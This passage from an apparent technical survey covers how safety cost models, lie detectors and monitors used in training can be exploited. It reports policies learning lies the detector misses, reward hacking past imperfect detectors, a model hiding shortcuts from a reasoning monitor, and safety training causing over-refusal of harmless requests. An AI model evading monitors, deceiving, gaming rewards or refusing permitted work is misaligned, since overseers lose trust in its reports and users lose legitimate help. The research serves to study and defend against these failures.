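Extra safety training often makes a single model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared training methods using 500 harmless requests and a standard set of harmful ones. Models trained with R2D, an existing method, refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too. The paper's own method struck a better balance, but models trained with it still refused some harmless requests. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) found that safety training on human preferences could push over-refusal above its original level in models that read images as well as text. The paper's own training data produced higher safety scores and less over-refusal than rival data sets, so better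 data can ease the trade-off.

Instructions can have the same effect as training. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), one extra sentence in the safety prompt raised the safety rate by more than 10% on average. When given long lists of rules, the models tended to match harmless requests to prohibited categories that didn't apply, and refused them.

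### Exploitation measured in control tasks

The lock-picking score, XSTest and the table of 1,000 answers test cost models on fixed sets of answers. These tests reveal errors that a policy could use, but not whether training moves a policy toward those errors. To find out, researchers must train a policy against the learned cost and then measure its true harm. That harm is easy to measure with simulated robots, because the simulator records every violation.

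In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained robots against costs learned in several ways. One method applied Safe RLHF's combination of comparisons and labels to whole episodes. Another, RLSF, used feedback on segments of episodes to decide whether each step was safe or unsafe. They then compared these robots' true costs with those of robots trained on the true cost function.

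| Task and limit | Trained on true cost | Comparisons and labels | RLSF | Dead zone added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 8.2 | 18.5 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 20.1 | 34.9 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 4.3 | 37.5 |

The comparison method broke the true limit on these three tasks and on two of three others. Policies trained on the true cost exceeded the limit by about 3% on Goal and Push, so the optimizer explains little of the excess. All the policies trained on learned costs met the limits those costs imposed, so this is measured exploitation of the learned costs.

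RLSF had the opposite problem. Its robots stayed far below the limit but scored 5.8 on Goal and −2.0 on Button, while training on the true cost gave 23.5 and 9.0, respectively.

Li and colleagues trace the excess to the comparison loss, which trains the model to learn the order of episodes better than the size of their costs. Suppose nine episodes cost 10 each and a tenth costs 150, because one collision led to several more. The average is 24, above a limit of 20. A cost model could score the nine safe episodes at −1 and the bad one at +3 and still get every comparison and label right. The average score would be −0.6, and the policy would appear to meet its limit. This error would also occur on a fixed set of episodes, so the search for reward did not create all of it.

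Their remedy, a dead zone, adds a safety margin δ to the loss for unsafe episodes only. The loss changes from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ), which pushes an unsafe episode's score C above δ instead of just above zero. With δ = 1, average true cost was below the limit on all six tasks. Setting δ to 0.1 helped only slightly, and setting it to 2 made the robots too cautious.

*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) used even less information. Each training example was a stretch of behavior with a single label, safe or unsafe, from which the model learned both the cost of each step and the total budget. A simple version estimates the probability of safety as σ(b − Σc), where b is the budget and Σc is the sum of the step costs. The labels don't determine these values uniquely, because adding the same amount to the budget and to the total cost leaves the probability unchanged.

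Low and Kumar trained their cost models to about 95% accuracy before policy training began. With the simple model, the average true cost still reached 284 on Hopper and 100 on HalfCheetah, against a budget of 25. The standard deviation on Hopper was 289 across eight runs. Training on the true cost also went slightly over budget on Hopper, at 29.

A second model, which multiplies together the safety scores for each step, kept the average true cost within budget on all 12 tasks. Low and Kumar kept retraining both models on newly labeled behavior, and the simple model received more labels than the second. The simple model was also highly accurate at the start, but accuracy and new labels were not enough to make it safe to optimize.

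There is little direct evidence of this kind for chatbot cost models. Dai and colleagues had people judge harm after training but didn't track it as optimization pressure increased, so their results can't show whether harm would eventually rise again, the way the gold score eventually fell in the reward-model experiments. Pandit and colleagues tested two policies on 120 prompts designed to break the safeguards, and 106 of the CS-RLHF policy's answers scored as safe, compared with 22 of the Safe RLHF policy's. But the scores came from the same classifier that had guided the CS-RLHF policy's training. CS-RLHF had a much smaller advantage when people compared the two policies' answers to 1,172 prompts. They found its answers less harmful in 58% of cases and more harmful in 39%.

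### New labels on the current policy's answers

Developers can update a cost model with labels on the current policy's outputs. Safe RLHF did this in each of its three rounds. The cost model classified 95.6% of answers correctly in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. A likely cause of the drop is that the first round removed the most obvious harm and left harder cases, but the team also changed the prompts between rounds. Without a comparison run that kept the first cost model, nobody can tell how much of the overall fall in harmful answers came from updating it.

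New labels help because they cover the kinds of answers the policy gives now, but the next training run changes the policy again. Capping how much likelier any answer can become, as a quantilizer does, would also limit how much the cost model's average understatement of harm can grow, but ordinary KL penalties set no such cap. Labeling is also likely to miss rare errors. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful in a way that the cost model misses, a sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Safe RLHF measured each round's drift from the previous round's policy, so drift could build up over the three rounds.

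Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of renewing reward models. They ran four rounds with a small language model, adding preferences on 1,000 prompts each round, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive at such distances. Most designs improved little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

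Using the preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no significant gain over using the newest one, at least with the smaller reward models. In every round, the proxy's scores moved closer to the gold scores at first, then diverged again as the policy moved beyond the answers in the data. This is direct evidence that new labels don't keep the proxy accurate as training continues.

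The policy each round started from also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was the most robust, though it discards earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round couldn't recover once they had overoptimized, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Safe RLHF also continued from the previous policy, but it used a much heavier KL penalty, and its answers kept improving in people's judgment.

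### Searching for errors before the policy does

Adversarial training looks for a proxy's errors in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find answers that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. For an answer above that threshold, the adversary's reward is

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the score from the model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second model, and λ is usually greater than 1. The team then added about 1,000 of the resulting answers to the training data as the worse half of a pair and trained a new reward model from scratch.

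The attack worked on three leading reward models, and human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the errors it found in each. One model, for example, gave high scores to answers without punctuation. An automatic judge, Llama 405B, confirmed only 24% of the attacks on a model for which people confirmed 83%, so developers who rely on such a judge may miss many errors.

Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later decline. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Two reward models can therefore score almost the same on a fixed test but differ greatly in how long a policy can train against them before its quality declines.

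After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded, which means that this search method could find no more errors. A different search might find more, and this one can't detect an error that both reward models share. The full procedure took 672 hours of processor time, three times as much as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial answers made the policy worse, probably because the answers were too similar.

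Later work supports this approach. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained on adversarially trained reward models drifted less from the reference policy, and a language-model judge preferred them. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase the judge's preference. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and train an auditor to recognize exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activity. The auditor then lowers the reward for those answers during policy training. It also helped suppress exploits in areas where it had no training, but it is another learned proxy, and policy training can find its errors too.

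All three methods targeted reward models. An adversary for a cost model would look for answers with low harm scores that a second judge rates as harmful. Designers would also need people to check those answers, because a cost model trained on unchecked examples could learn to flag anything unfamiliar, and the policy would then refuse more harmless requests. Bukharin and colleagues could treat unusual answers with a low second score as bad without this check, because a reward model that wrongly rejects a few good answers does little damage.

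## Safety classifiers and detectors as a training signal

A cost model scores every answer for harm, while a detector flags only one kind of bad behavior, such as lying or cheating on a task. Developers evaluate a detector by its true positive rate, the share of bad outputs it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of good outputs it flags by mistake. A policy rewarded for avoiding flags can do so by behaving well or by behaving badly in ways the detector misses. The detector alone can't distinguish these outcomes, so experiments need a separate judge.

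### A lie detector in the labeling step

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with two imagined kinds of labeler. Cheap labelers usually prefer a plausible lie to the truth because they don't notice the lie, while expensive labelers check the facts and usually prefer the truth. To save money, the developer runs a lie detector on every answer and sends only the flagged ones to the expensive labelers. This method is called SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors).

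The experiments used DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples written by leading language models. Each example contains background facts for an assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer, and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, a filtering error has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the error, and the deceptive one denies any incident.

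The detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, using activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each answer. Loosening the threshold for flagging an answer raised the share of lies caught from about 35% to 99.8%, but it also raised the share of truthful answers flagged from almost none to 25%.

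They simulated the labelers with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. The probability of preferring the lie in a pair was

exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)),

which is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The 2025 paper gives the second figure as 5%, but its formula gives 12%.)

The team first trained a model to imitate the preferred answers, then used it as both the starting point and the reference policy for further training. They trained some policies with GRPO, against a reward model fitted to the preferences, and others with DPO, on the preference pairs. The detector affected only the labels, so no policy trained directly on its outputs. The team then used GPT-4o to classify whether the policies' answers to new questions were deceptive, and its classifications matched human judgments 91% of the time.

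### Honest or merely undetected

The honesty of the policies trained with GRPO changed abruptly with detector quality. They lied in more than 85% of answers when the detector's true positive rate was below about 75%, and were mostly honest when it was higher. In one comparison on 100 prompts, a policy trained with a 57% true positive rate lied 93% of the time, and one trained with a 95% rate lied 8% of the time. DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic true positive rates. Even with weak detectors, they never lied in more than 65% of answers, according to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the study from the research organization FAR.AI.

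The rewards imply a threshold that Cundy and Gleave don't calculate. Suppose a policy lies without regard to the detector, so the detector catches its lies at the ordinary rate t. A lie then earns an average of

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

while the truth earns 1. Lying pays only if t is below one third. At a true positive rate of 70%, such a lie would earn −0.1, yet GRPO policies trained at that rate lied in most of their answers. Training must have favored the particular lies that the detector misses. The policies did in fact evade the detector used in their own training with very high probability.

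This calculation simplifies the experiment. It assumes the policy received the rewards directly, but the policy trained on a reward model fitted to noisy preferences. If that model gave detected and undetected lies the same reward, it would favor lying whenever lies won more than half the comparisons. This happens at true positive rates below 38%, so the conclusion hardly changes. The calculation also leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that the detector would catch a policy's unselected lies as often as the lies in the dataset.

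DPO policies seemed to learn more about how often labelers prefer lies than about which lies escape detection. When the detector's true positive rate is 82%, labelers would prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs, and a DPO policy trained at that rate lied 15% of the time. DPO trains on only one fixed pair per question, so it is less able than GRPO to isolate what undetected lies have in common.

*Avoiding AI Deception* also reports that a stronger KL penalty restored much of the honesty. When the detector's true positive rate was about 68%, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.5 cut the deception rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. The penalty can't be expected to remove lies that the reference model itself produces, and at this true positive rate, roughly 30% of the preferred answers that the reference model was trained to imitate are lies. At a true positive rate of about 91%,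 the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

### Too few exceptions to learn from

Even an excellent detector leaves an incentive to lie, because an undetected lie still earns twice as much reward as the truth. But a higher true positive rate gives the reward model fewer examples of successful lying to learn from. Among 60,000 lies, a 70% true positive rate leaves 18,000 undetected, a 90% rate leaves 6,000 and a 99% rate leaves 600. Cundy and Gleave attribute the honesty seen at a true positive rate of about 90% to the reward model's failure to learn these exceptions.

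Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a second reward model on the true reward of each answer instead of on comparisons. It represented the labeling scheme more accurately, and policies trained on it generally lied more at the same true positive rate. A more accurate reward model can therefore remove the protection, much as a perfect simulator did in offline reinforcement learning. Cundy and Gleave expect larger reward models to need fewer examples to learn the exceptions, but they expect detectors to improve too when they read the activations of larger models. Their experiments with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

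### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They trained with a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty throughout training with PID control, which is also used to stabilize Lagrange multipliers, so that models of every size diverged about equally from their reference models.

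The main measure was undetected deception, the share of all answers that were deceptive but missed by a fixed-threshold version of the detector. When the detector used for labeling had a true positive rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 14% for the largest. The decline with size was robust only at true positive rates of 80% or more. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier decline, which was significant at rates of 90% and 99%.

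Some of the remaining deception may come from the labels. The simulated labelers prefer a lie in 12% of the pairs where the detector catches it, so at a 99% true positive rate, lies make up between 12 and 13% of the preferred answers. A model that only imitated those answers would lie at about the same rate.

The study also found the danger that Cundy and Gleave had predicted. At true positive rates of 80% or less, larger reward models preferred undetected lies to honest answers more strongly, but larger reference models lied less, which more than offset this. In most comparisons, the reference policy's honesty and the reward model's preference for lies had effects of similar size on the final policy. These results are encouraging for preference learning with limited drift, but they are weaker evidence about long reinforcement learning runs with little or no KL penalty, where the policy would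 be less closely tied to an honest reference.

### False alarms when the data change

Detectors worked well when their training data came from the same source as the fine-tuning data. A developer often won't have labeled lies from that source, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on MASK, which contains prompts that pressure a model to deceive, and on TrueFalseFacts, a small collection of simple true and false statements. They then applied these detectors to DolusChat, with the threshold set to catch 90% of lies.

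Undetected deception stayed close to its earlier level, but false alarms rose sharply. The last column below shows how this would affect reviewers if 1% of all answers were lies.

| Model | Detector trained on | Honest answers flagged | Answers reviewed per lie caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.3 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 5 |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 16 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 3 |
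| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | 48–75 |

A similar problem arose when the detector had learned from other models' text but the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on its own answers. At high true positive rates, the detector flagged more than half of all truthful answers. SOLiD is meant to reduce expensive labeling, and this many false alarms would remove most of the saving.

A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, needs no expensive labelers once the detector is ready. It gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, true or not. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that it led to about as much undetected deception as the standard method, roughly 10 to 20% when the detector's true positive rate was 90% or more.

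In principle, false alarms should weaken this version. If the detector flags a share f of honest answers, honest answers get an average reward of 1 − 2f. Lying gets more reward whenever the detector catches less than (1 + 2f)/3 of the policy's lies. That threshold is one third with no false alarms, but two thirds if the detector flags half of all honest answers. The experiments didn't show this effect, even with a MASK detector that flagged up to about half of honest answers. But DolusChat measures only honesty, so a policy that avoided useful kinds of answer because they often set off false alarms could still score well.

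Both studies use lies that contradict facts in the prompt, so a monitor that reads the conversation could catch them easily, probably more easily than the probe. Every comparison pairs a truth with a lie, which is rare in real preference data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also did not test reasoning models, whose long written reasoning might make deception harder to detect.

### Penalizing flagged answers or leaving them out

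A developer who puts a detector inside the reinforcement learning loop can either penalize a flagged answer, which keeps it in the batch with a lower reward, or screen it out, so that training ignores it.

The difference is easiest to see in GRPO's advantages, which measure each answer's reward relative to the rest of its group. Suppose a policy writes eight programs for a problem it can't yet solve. Four are honest but wrong and get a reward of 0. The other four cheat the grader and get 1, but the detector flags three of them. The penalty lowers each flagged program's reward to −1.

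| Program | Number | Advantage with a penalty | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but wrong | 4 | +0.38 | −0.50 |
| Cheating, flagged | 3 | −1.13 | None |
| Cheating, missed | 1 | +1.89 | +2.00 |

The four cheating programs have a total advantage of −1.5 with the penalty and +2.0 with screening. If the programs are similar enough, the penalty discourages cheating in general, while screening encourages it and discourages honest attempts. But the program the detector missed gets a large positive advantage with either method. If the policy can learn what distinguishes such programs from the ones the detector catches, neither method removes the incentive to write more of them.

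A benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task, compared the two methods in real training. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let incorrect programs pass. Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO with no intervention, it successfully exploited the loophole in about 79%.

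With a perfect detector, the penalty kept reward hacking near zero. Screening allowed a reward hacking rate of 0.9%, which rose slowly during training even though no successful hack contributed to an update. The policy kept making related attempts that had not been screened out, and these became more common.

The gap was wider with imperfect detectors. Each setting had three runs, and most runs either stayed almost free of reward hacking or ended with a lot of it. Across all the detectors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. However, policies trained with screening solved 2.3% more problems than those trained with a penalty and an equally accurate detector. When a detector wrongly flags a program, a penalty discourages whatever the program did well, while screening only discards the program.

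Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a detector prevented hacking when used as a penalty. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy allowed 15% hacking on average because one of its three runs failed. A linear probe with only 80% accuracy during training prevented hacking in all three of its runs. A language model used as a judge was only about 50% accurate, but it caught 85 to 95% of the hacks and gave some protection. It also flagged many programs that weren't hacks, and the policies trained with it learned noticeably less about programming.

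In the runs that failed, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In the other runs, it fell only slightly or rose. This is consistent with training having selected hacks that the detectors missed, but there were too few failed runs to be sure. These results come from one small model and one loophole, so they support penalties over screening only tentatively.

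### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and developers monitor that text for signs of cheating. Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The run did not contribute to any released model.

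*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the run. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model did not mention in its reasoning would have increased from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a modest improvement even though the total had risen.

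In Google's comparison run, where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, though one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The finding agrees with an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), which Cundy and Gleave summarize. That team penalized reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, and the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Google now cites its own accidental result as an example of why it does not penalize the content of its models' reasoning.

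Penalizing a policy's reasoning is an especially poor way to remove unwanted behavior, because the reasoning does no harm itself and is only evidence of that behavior. The policy can avoid the penalty entirely without changing any of its actions. A lie detector applied to answers at least targets the behavior that developers want to remove.

### The dispute over training on detectors

The case against using detectors in training rests on incentives. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let g be the extra reward from an undetected violation, q the chance of detection, and s the difference between the rewards for an undetected violation and a detected one. Breaking the rule pays when

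g > qs.

In the lie-detector experiments, g is 1 and s is 3, which gives the threshold of one third. Training then favors treating safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as information about what the designers want. Baum argues that more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. A better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to evade it, and even one failure may be unacceptable if the agent could do great harm.

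Developers can increase s, since they can set penalties as high as they like. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines when this deters violations. In its economic model, even rare random audits can deter every kind of agent if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will happen, and penalties can be large enough. But if an agent can erase the evidence at a cost below what it gains from the violation, no penalty or audit frequency will deter every kind. Stronger auditing also means that the violations that still occur are better hidden.

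A learned detector with a blind spot resembles the case of erased evidence. If a policy finds violations that the detector catches once in a thousand times, the loss s must exceed a thousand times the gain g to deter them. If the detector never catches them, no penalty is large enough, and the developer must reduce g instead. Gans and Holden suggest, for example, giving an agent credit for stopping when it can't complete a task legitimately. With SOLiD, reducing g would mean using better labelers, because the policy would gain nothing by lying if labelers didn't prefer undetected lies.

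The best argument for training with a detector is that leaving it out doesn't remove the incentive to deceive. Without one, the cheap labelers in the experiments would prefer the lie in 73% of pairs, and training would reward lying openly. Cundy and Gleave agree that optimizing against a monitor generally seems unwise. But they expect developers to adopt such methods anyway to save money, and they found conditions where the methods produced mostly honest policies. They recommend a true positive rate above 90% on the relevant data, off-policy training, strong regularization toward an honest reference model, and a separate monitor that is never used in training.

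These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the incentive argument concerns the policy that would earn the most reward and the experiments tested policies produced by a limited amount of training. DPO and a strong KL penalty helped because they kept training well short of the highest-reward policy. That protection weakens as developers train for longer, explore more answers and lower the KL penalty, as they often do for reasoning models and agents.

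Training on a detector also makes it less reliable as a test. The GRPO policy lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of those answers scored below the detector's training threshold, so a developer relying on that threshold would have concluded that the policy was honest. Many of them still scored higher than truthful answers, and a stricter threshold could have caught them but would also have raised more false alarms. The detector's ordinary threshold would have been a more trustworthy warning if the developer had kept the detector out of training. Training on a detector therefore makes most sense when the labels would otherwise reward the bad behavior and the developer has another good way to measure it.

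Most arguments about which traits training will select for are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. When a model is penalized for lies that a detector flags, such measurements could show early in the run whether the penalty is reducing lying overall or only the lies the detector catches.

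## Checks outside training: held-out tests and filters on single actions

Developers can keep a safety check out of training in two ways. They can test a finished policy on data the optimizer never used. They can also check each action just before it takes effect and block the ones that look too dangerous.

### Train first, then test on held-out prompts

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a held-out test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, is a Seldonian algorithm, which means that the user chooses a failure probability δ and the algorithm must not return an unsafe solution more often than that. Since the data may be too few to keep this promise, the algorithm must also be able to return no solution at all. HC-RLHF has four steps:

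1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy for high reward on the training set, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce an inflated constraint. The average cost plus K standard deviations must not exceed the limit L.
3. Let the trained policy answer the m test prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute the upper bound U = c̄ + ts/√m. Here c̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the scores, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution.
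4. Return the policy if U is at or below L. Otherwise return "no solution found", after which the developer might keep an older model.

The guarantee comes entirely from the last two steps. An unsafe policy has a true average cost above L, so it can pass only if U falls below that average. The policy is fixed at this stage, so a pointwise bound is enough, and U fails as a bound with probability at most δ. The formula assumes a normally distributed average score, which is a good approximation for large test sets.

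The inflated constraint in step 2 only makes the policy more likely to pass. Training checks the same prompts many times, so a policy can do well on them partly by luck. Chittepu and colleagues therefore chose a large K of 4t/√B + 2t/√m, where B is the batch size. With a δ of 10%, batches of 128 answers and 4,000 test prompts, K would be about 0.5, while the margin in the final test would be only 0.02 standard deviations.

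To measure the failure rate, the team ran HC-RLHF 30 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, resampled data sets of 1,000 prompts, a limit of zero and a δ of 10%. All 30 policies passed the test and proved safe on a large separate data set. Thirty runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so they barely support the promised maximum of 10%. But because none of the policies were unsafe, the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe ones.

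The team also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run at each limit. HC-RLHF met all five limits, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

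### What a pass certifies

The guarantee covers the learned cost, not true harm. The optimizer has never used the test prompts, but it has trained against the cost model that grades the answers. If it has found a kind of harmful answer that the cost model scores as harmless, such answers will also score well on new prompts. A larger test set would measure the learned cost more precisely but would not correct the cost model's errors.

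HC-RLHF's cost model also has no fixed zero, because Chittepu and colleagues left out the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. A limit of 0 or −12 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm. The limit applies to the average cost, so very safe answers can still offset harmful ones. The guarantee also depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as in the test, which attackers will not do.

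If people judged the test answers, the results would no longer depend on the cost model, but measuring rare harms requires large samples. If reliable judges find no harmful answers among 30,000, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below one in 10,000.

The probability that a policy which has passed is unsafe can be much higher than δ. Suppose a training method produces 990 policies just over the limit for every 10 safe ones. A test with a 5% error rate passes about 50 of the unsafe policies. Even if it also passes all 10 safe ones, about 83% of the policies that pass are unsafe, although the method returns an unsafe policy only 5% of the time, as guaranteed.

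### Trying again after a failure

A developer who gets "no solution found" will probably change something and try again. With 20 independent tries at a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false pass can be as high as 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) if every policy is just over the limit.

The developer can restore the overall 5% error rate by allowing each of the 20 tests only 0.25%. This makes the margin 1.7 times as wide, so keeping the original margin takes about 2.9 times as many test prompts. If the number of attempts is unknown, the developer can allow attempt k an error rate of δ/(k(k + 1)), because these rates add up to at most δ however many attempts there are. With δ = 5%, the twentieth attempt would have to pass at an error rate of 0.012%.

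Fresh test prompts for every attempt are expensive, and reusing the old ones is sometimes acceptable. Suppose the developer learns only whether each policy passed and stops at the first pass. The second policy is then whatever the developer would try after one failure, the third is whatever they would try after two, and so on. The test data don't affect this list, so the correction for 20 tries remains valid. If the developer looks at the scores or reads the failed answers, later policies depend on the test data, which have in effect become training data.

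### From average harm to a single action

A policy can pass a test of its average behavior and still take a disastrous action now and then. A filter can apply a limit to each action, but a limit on the action's expected harm may not be enough. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study choices such as a drug dose, where a higher dose increases both the expected side effects and their variability. Their method requires the actual cost to stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. In their model, a dose meets this requirement if

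g(μ + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ L,

where g is the strength of the dose on a scale from 0 to 1, μ is the expected cost at full strength and κ bounds the noise.

If μ, κ and L are all 1, a limit on expected cost allows the full dose, but with symmetric noise about half of patients would exceed the limit. For a δ of 1%, the stricter rule allows a strength of only about 0.25. Since μ is unknown, the algorithm estimates it from past patients and uses the high end of its plausible range. In experiments, the algorithm led to substantially fewer violations than methods that limit expected cost. The basic version needs a known bound on the noise and assumes that expected cost is a weighted sum of the patient's features.

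### The worst prediction among plausible theories

Few harms outside such settings follow a known formula. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start instead from a collection of theories about how the world produces the data. Each theory has a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior weight as data arrive. Each theory also predicts the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The filter, or guardrail, takes the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

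The guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight to decide which are plausible. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose five theories make the following predictions about one action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Fraction of combined weight | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.29 | 0.2% |
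| C | 10% | 0.11 | 1% |
| D | 4% | 0.04 | 30% |
| E | 1% | 0.01 | 90% |

With an α of 0.05, the guardrail keeps A, B and C and estimates the harm at 1%. With 0.02 it also keeps D, and the estimate rises to 30%. With 0.005 it keeps all five, and the estimate is 90%. The ordinary weighted average of the predictions is 2.3%, so the "worst case" at an α of 0.05 is less cautious than the average.

The theorem gives the α that makes the estimate a valid bound. Let θ* be the true theory and P(θ*) its prior weight. If α < δP(θ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

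true probability of harm ≤ highest prediction among the theories kept,

for every action and at every time.

The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight does not increase on average as data arrive. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δP(θ*), which is more than α. When this holds, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, because the combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1. The highest prediction among the theories kept is then at least as high as the true theory's.

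This bound is uniform, so it holds however hard an agent searches for an approved action. But because of the condition on the prior, the theorem doesn't apply if the true theory has no prior weight. If its weight is one in a million, a δ of 5% requires an α below one in 20 million, and the guardrail must then consider many far-fetched theories, some of which will predict harm from nearly any action. The paper also has a simpler rule for independent data from a fixed distribution, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. This rule's bound eventually becomes valid, but the theorem doesn't specify how many observations that takes.

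### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and its average reward is the number of its features that also appear in a hidden list. The agent starts with 1,024 equally weighted theories, one for each possible list. Every reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so high reward and harm go together. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. The team ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail.

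When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but with a rejection threshold of 10%, early deaths eventually reduced reward by more than the extra risk added. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the weighted average of all predictions, and neither was consistently better.

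With 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above 0.001. In practice, the estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this count covered all actions, most of which were not very dangerous. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

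For comparison, the team included a guardrail that knew the true theory, and with a rejection threshold of 10% it still allowed many deaths. An agent that took a 10% risk of death at every step would die in 93% of 25-step episodes. To keep the risk below 1% per episode, the threshold would have to be about 0.04%. Long-running agents take far more than 25 actions, so their thresholds would need to be much lower, and estimating such small probabilities is hard. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the tests as toy settings in which a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly.

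### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

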